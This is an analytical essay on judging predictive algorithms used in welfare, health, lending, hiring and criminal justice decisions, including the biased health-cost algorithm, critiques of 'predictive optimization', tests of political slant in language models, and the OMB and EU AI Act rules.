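A stand-in can still be good enough. Coston and colleagues cite a study in which the Allegheny tool's score for removal from home was also higher for children who later went to hospital with injuries. This is useful evidence because hospitals record injuries independently of the welfare office's decisions, although a correlation across many children doesn't show that the score is right about any one family.

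Past decisions can also distort the outcome a model is trained to predict. One model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of returning to hospital, because hospitals had often sent them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. A hospital that treated asthma as a sign of low risk would have withdrawn the care that lowered the risk. A child-welfare model can make the same mistake if investigators helped the families in its records. It may then screen out the families who would benefit most.

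### Accuracy, costs and the present procedure

A model's accuracy in one place is weak evidence that it will be accurate elsewhere. Epic, a large American health software company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed the tool had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition above one who doesn't, so random guessing gives 0.5. A 2021 study found an AUC of 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling the single version meant for all hospitals.

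The people in the test data may also differ from the people the model will score. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it accepts them, and HireVue trained its models on people the employer had already hired. Coston and colleagues cite lending research in which gaps between groups looked much smaller among approved borrowers than among all applicants. An employer could get better evidence by interviewing a random sample of the applicants its model rejects.

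The next step is to set the threshold. Let *p* be a person's risk, *F* the cost of wrongly flagging someone and *M* the cost of missing someone. Flagging is worthwhile when the expected cost of a miss is larger than that of a false alarm:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If a missed reoffender is 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, the lowest of the estimates Chouldechova cites, the risk threshold for treating a defendant as dangerous is 28%. If it is 15 times as bad, the threshold is about 6%. A court could therefore treat a defendant with a 15% risk of reoffending as safe or dangerous, depending on which estimate it believed.

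The formula also assumes that acting on a flag always prevents the harm. If acting prevents it only half the time, *M* should be halved, which raises the threshold from 28% to 43%.

An organisation has to compare even an accurate model with the way it makes the decision now. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with little or no legal expertise predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did. In the same study, a simple formula using two facts about each defendant nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137. That is a reason to prefer the simple formula, which a defendant can check, but it doesn't show that judges do better.

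Nevada's requirement that its unemployment appeals tool get nine in ten rulings right is hard to assess without knowing how often experienced referees agree with each other. The standard is worse than current practice if two referees would agree on 95% of appeals, but may be an improvement if they would agree on 85%. The state also needs to know which cases the tool gets wrong, because wrongly refusing benefits to someone with no other income usually does more harm than wrongly paying someone for a few weeks.

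### Appeals and checks after launch

An appeal is of little use if the person hearing it can't overrule the model. Idaho used a formula to limit Medicaid help for people with developmental disabilities, and some of them had their help cut suddenly and drastically. Officials who heard appeals told people that they, the officials, had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result. The state at first called the formula a trade secret. A lawsuit forced the state to disclose it and revealed that the formula's makers had discarded two-thirds of their records because of errors and data that made no sense.

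Counting successful appeals is also a poor way to estimate errors. About 12,500 people appealed immigration decisions in the English test affair and 3,600 won, but only a fraction of those won by disproving the cheating allegation. Other innocent people may have been unable to prove their innocence or may never have appealed. An organisation learns more by having staff recheck a random sample of all decisions, including uncontested ones.

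Models need regular checks because people and circumstances change. For example, applicants who learn that a computer reads their CVs fill them with words from the job advertisement, which makes a given score less informative than it was when the employer tested the model.

### The health-cost algorithm

A model can predict its target well and still be unsuitable. One example is a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, with access to both its scores and the patients' medical histories, which outside researchers rarely get.

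The hospitals wanted to find patients with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. A score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the programme automatically, and one above the 55th led to a review by the patient's doctor.

Sick people usually cost more to treat, so cost is a natural stand-in for need, but spending also depends on whether a person can get treatment. Suppose two people have the same illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and has bills of $12,000, while the other can't take time off work and has bills of $7,000. A model that predicts both bills to the dollar will still rank the second person as less needy.

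That happened on a large scale to Black patients, on whom the health system spent less than on equally sick White patients. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports on a study of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Black patients had to be sicker to qualify as very high-risk, and those who did had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with similar scores.

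Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the algorithm selected for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the figure would have been 46.5% if equally sick patients had been equally likely to be selected. In a programme with 1,000 places, about 288 places would have gone to different people.

An audit of selection rates would have missed this. Black patients were only about 12% of the people in the study, so the algorithm was already selecting them roughly one and a half times as often as White patients. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs would probably have missed it too. The researchers found the fault only when they compared the scores with a separate measure of health.

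#### Why better provenance would not have helped

The records showed real bills that insurers had paid, and the amounts were presumably about right. A list of every hospital, year and licence would have confirmed this. More records of the same kind would only have made the algorithm better at predicting cost.

In other cases the records themselves are flawed. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines a risk score that relied on family history, which was less fully reported for Black participants. The score underestimated their risk when it ignored race. Taking race into account improved its calibration and raised Black participants' share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%. Notes on how clinics had collected family histories could have given early warning of the problem.

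#### Why the correction served the programme's aim

The maker confirmed the problem in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and active chronic conditions. To measure the improvement, the researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score and counted the extra illnesses among the Black patients. PBS reports that the original algorithm had failed to account for nearly 50,000 chronic conditions and that the new one reduced this figure by 84%. (Chicago Booth gives 86%.)

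The correction didn't require anyone to set a racial quota or assume that the two groups were equally healthy. The programme existed to help people with complex needs, and the new version was better at finding them. A White patient in a remote area with serious illnesses and low bills should also have moved up the list. The change reduced bias and made the algorithm more accurate at what the hospitals said they wanted it to do, so critics who say that reducing bias means sacrificing accuracy are wrong about this case.

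A hospital could reply that its real aim is to save money. Predicted cost would then be more relevant, but the hospital would need to know how much of each patient's cost extra care could prevent. It would also have to defend that aim openly to patients and doctors who thought the places went to the sickest.

Chronic conditions are also an imperfect target, because a person who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes. The new version may therefore still underestimate some people's needs.

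### The case against deciding by prediction

Wang and colleagues think faults like this one are typical of a category of decision-making they call predictive optimization. It covers any system that uses machine learning to predict a person's future and makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. It excludes systems that automate a written eligibility rule and models trained to copy past decisions by human graders.

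They make seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, because the people at highest risk aren't always the ones whom help would benefit most.
- The target differs from what matters.
- The people in the training data differ from the people the model judges.
- Nobody can predict individual lives very accurately.
- Technical fixes can't remove the causes of differences between groups.
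- Proper appeals use up the savings that justified automation.
- People change their behaviour to suit the model.

They checked eight widely used or especially consequential systems and found at least partial evidence for every objection in each one. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless the developer can show otherwise, and offer 27 questions that a developer should have to answer.

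Some defenders think that prediction is often all a decision-maker needs. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compare such cases to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a rain forecast because the umbrella won't affect the weather. Their main example is hip and knee surgery, which does little for a patient who is likely to die before recovering. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real problem in which the decision-maker could ignore the effects of the decision. For example, higher bail can itself make reoffending more likely, and a higher interest rate can make default more likely.

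Wang and colleagues are right that a prediction alone is never enough to decide what to do, but their standard is very demanding. A college with fifty places in a tutoring scheme may reasonably give them to the students most likely to fail, even if it can't tell exactly whom tutoring helps most. Later it can compare similar students with and without a tutor and adjust the scheme.

Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang defend prediction by pointing to the faults of ordinary bureaucratic rules. Officials rarely state a programme's goal precisely or test whether the rules achieve it. They draw crude lines, such as a single income limit, and organised groups lobby to put their own members first. Choosing a target variable forces officials to say what they want. Wang and colleagues accept much of this, but reply that officials could test ordinary rules too, and that simple formulas a clerk can calculate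 by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning.

Wang and colleagues are less convincing when they claim that the faults are hard to fix. The makers of the health-cost algorithm, one of their eight systems, fixed most of the fault in its target by choosing a different target. Human prejudice is rarely so easy to measure or correct. Wang and colleagues suggest remedies, including simpler models and methods that estimate the effects of a decision, but they note that each remedy moves a system away from their definition. Their claim is therefore partly true by definition, since a system that meets the objections no longer fully belongs to the category.

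The evidence is also uneven. More than half of the 56 entries in their table of systems and objections record only partial or circumstantial evidence, including all seven for a life-insurance model. They attribute this to secretive developers and a lack of research. This is a fair explanation and a good reason to put the burden of proof on developers, but a weaker reason to assume that a system nobody has studied is bad.

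The amount of proof should depend on the stakes. Wang and colleagues see little harm in a travel agency predicting who might want a holiday. They ask for more proof when the decision-maker is a government, when the decision imposes a burden such as detention, and when people can't go elsewhere. For scarce benefits that nobody can allocate accurately, such as some research grants, they suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A lottery would be hard to justify for bail, because two people with the same record could get opposite results.

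### Whether political slant carries into decisions

A politically slanted chatbot won't necessarily make slanted decisions. In the largest direct comparison in the research covered here, Sakhawat and colleagues found that models' scores on political questionnaires didn't significantly predict their errors in rating news articles. They gave 26 models three questionnaires, then asked each model to rate the political bias of 1,063 articles on a seven-point scale from far left to far right, which produced 27,638 ratings. The models saw only the headline and first paragraph of each article, and the researchers compared their ratings with published ratings of each news outlet.

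On average, the models placed articles 0.26 points further left than the published ratings. They were also considerably better at recognising far-left articles than far-right ones. But models with more left-wing economic scores made no more errors on right-leaning articles (p = 0.855), and neither economic nor social scores predicted how a model rated centrist articles. The association that came closest to statistical significance was between culturally progressive scores and the gap in errors on far-right and far-left articles (p = 0.066).

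This is weaker evidence of no effect than it may seem, because the comparison included only 26 models and nearly all of them fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass Test. With so few models and so little variation in their political slant, the comparison could miss an effect. It also would not reveal errors that all the models made because of a shared slant.

The ratings are uncertain because they describe outlets, and a centrist newspaper can publish a left-leaning article. The average error is also puzzling. We would expect a left-leaning reader who treats their own views as neutral to see centrist news as right-leaning, but on average the models rated it as left-leaning. The result may have more to do with how the models interpret the labels than with their politics.

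Other experiments suggest that slant can affect practical tasks, such as hate speech detection (Feng and colleagues) and the translation of party speeches (Lerner and Yvon). In both cases the material was political or concerned identity groups. Political slant has much less opportunity to affect the output of a mortgage model whose only inputs are income, debts and missed payments.

Slant is therefore most likely to matter when the material reveals someone's politics, or when the decision depends on a disputed judgment.

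| Decision | Where a slant could enter | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a loan from payment records | Almost nowhere, unless the bank adds other information | Ordinary checks of accuracy by group |
| Screening CVs | Campaign work, or jobs with a union or church | Change the party on otherwise identical CVs |
| Removing online posts | What counts as an insult or a false claim | Change the target of the same insult |
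| Grading essays | Agreement with the student's argument | Submit equally good essays on both sides |
| Sorting unemployment appeals | Whether the model believes the worker or the employer | Compare errors in favour of each side |

To test a model that screens job applicants, an employer could take real CVs and add a line about volunteering for the Democrats, the Republicans or a local sports club. The sports club serves as a comparison because any volunteering might help an applicant. Detecting a small effect requires many CVs. If the model normally invites 30% of applicants and a party reference reduces that to 27%, the employer would need about 3,500 CVs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same CVs in every version would reduce that number.

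If the test found a difference, the employer could remove party references before the model reads the CVs, which is much easier than retraining it. Other clues would remain, such as a job at a trade union, so the employer would have to repeat the test.

Scale also matters. A manager who dislikes one party affects applicants to one firm, and they can apply elsewhere. If hundreds of firms use the same model, a small slant affects an applicant at each of those firms they apply to.

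### Rules that depend on the use

Some rules depend on how an organisation uses a model rather than how the model was trained. For US federal agencies, the main one is *Memo 25-21*, which OMB, part of the Executive Office of the President, issued in April 2025. It applies stricter rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. AI can be high-impact even if a human makes the final decision.

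The memo presumes that many uses are high-impact, including deciding on benefits, detecting fraud against public services, screening applicants for federal jobs, assessing asylum seekers and predicting crime. Unlike *Executive Order 14319*, the memo covers scoring models, however simple. An agency that uses a language model to sort claims has to satisfy both sets of rules.

Much of the memo matches the steps for judging suitability. Before launch, an agency must test the AI under conditions that reflect real use, assess whether the data suits the purpose and compare the AI's expected benefits with those of the existing process. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment. After launch, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026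 to document all this, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements, and small pilots are exempt.

In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) compare the memo with the Biden administration's version, which it replaced. Their main finding is that most of the structure survived, which is all the more notable because Friedler contributed to the earlier version. The new memo no longer requires agencies to notify people whom an AI-assisted decision harms or to let people opt out. It also cut the explicit requirement to look for and reduce discrimination, although agencies must still monitor for violations of civil rights law. The loss of notice seems the most serious for individuals, because people can't easily appeal against a model if they don't know that an agency used one.

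The European Union's AI Act also starts from how a system is used, but it binds private companies as well as governments. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts.

| | OMB's memo | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Federal agencies | Developers and users of high-risk systems, public or private |
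| What brings a system under the rules | Its output is a principal basis for a significant decision | Its intended purpose is on the list, or it is a safety part of certain regulated products |
| Main exceptions | Waivers, small pilots, national security systems | Narrow or preparatory tasks, unless the system profiles people; military and national security uses |
| Date | 3 April 2026 | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

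A European employer that screens CVs with a language model will therefore be subject to these rules, including the data standards in Article 10, from the end of 2027. An American company doing the same is subject to neither set of rules, though ordinary employment law and some state laws apply.

Neither set of rules requires a general test for political slant, but both cover some uses where slant would matter. OMB's list includes blocking or hiding protected speech, so an agency using a model for this would have to test how well it worked, and a sensible test would compare posts from both sides. The EU's list includes systems intended to influence how people vote. A general chatbot that leans left or right by accident would not normally count, because it isn't intended to influence votes.

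Both sets of rules also exclude software that only follows rules written by people. Raji and colleagues report that an Indiana project to automate welfare decisions increased application denials by 54%, and Wang and colleagues classify that system as hand-coded rules, not machine learning. A federal agency could do similar damage today with badly written rules, and the safeguards for high-impact AI would not apply.
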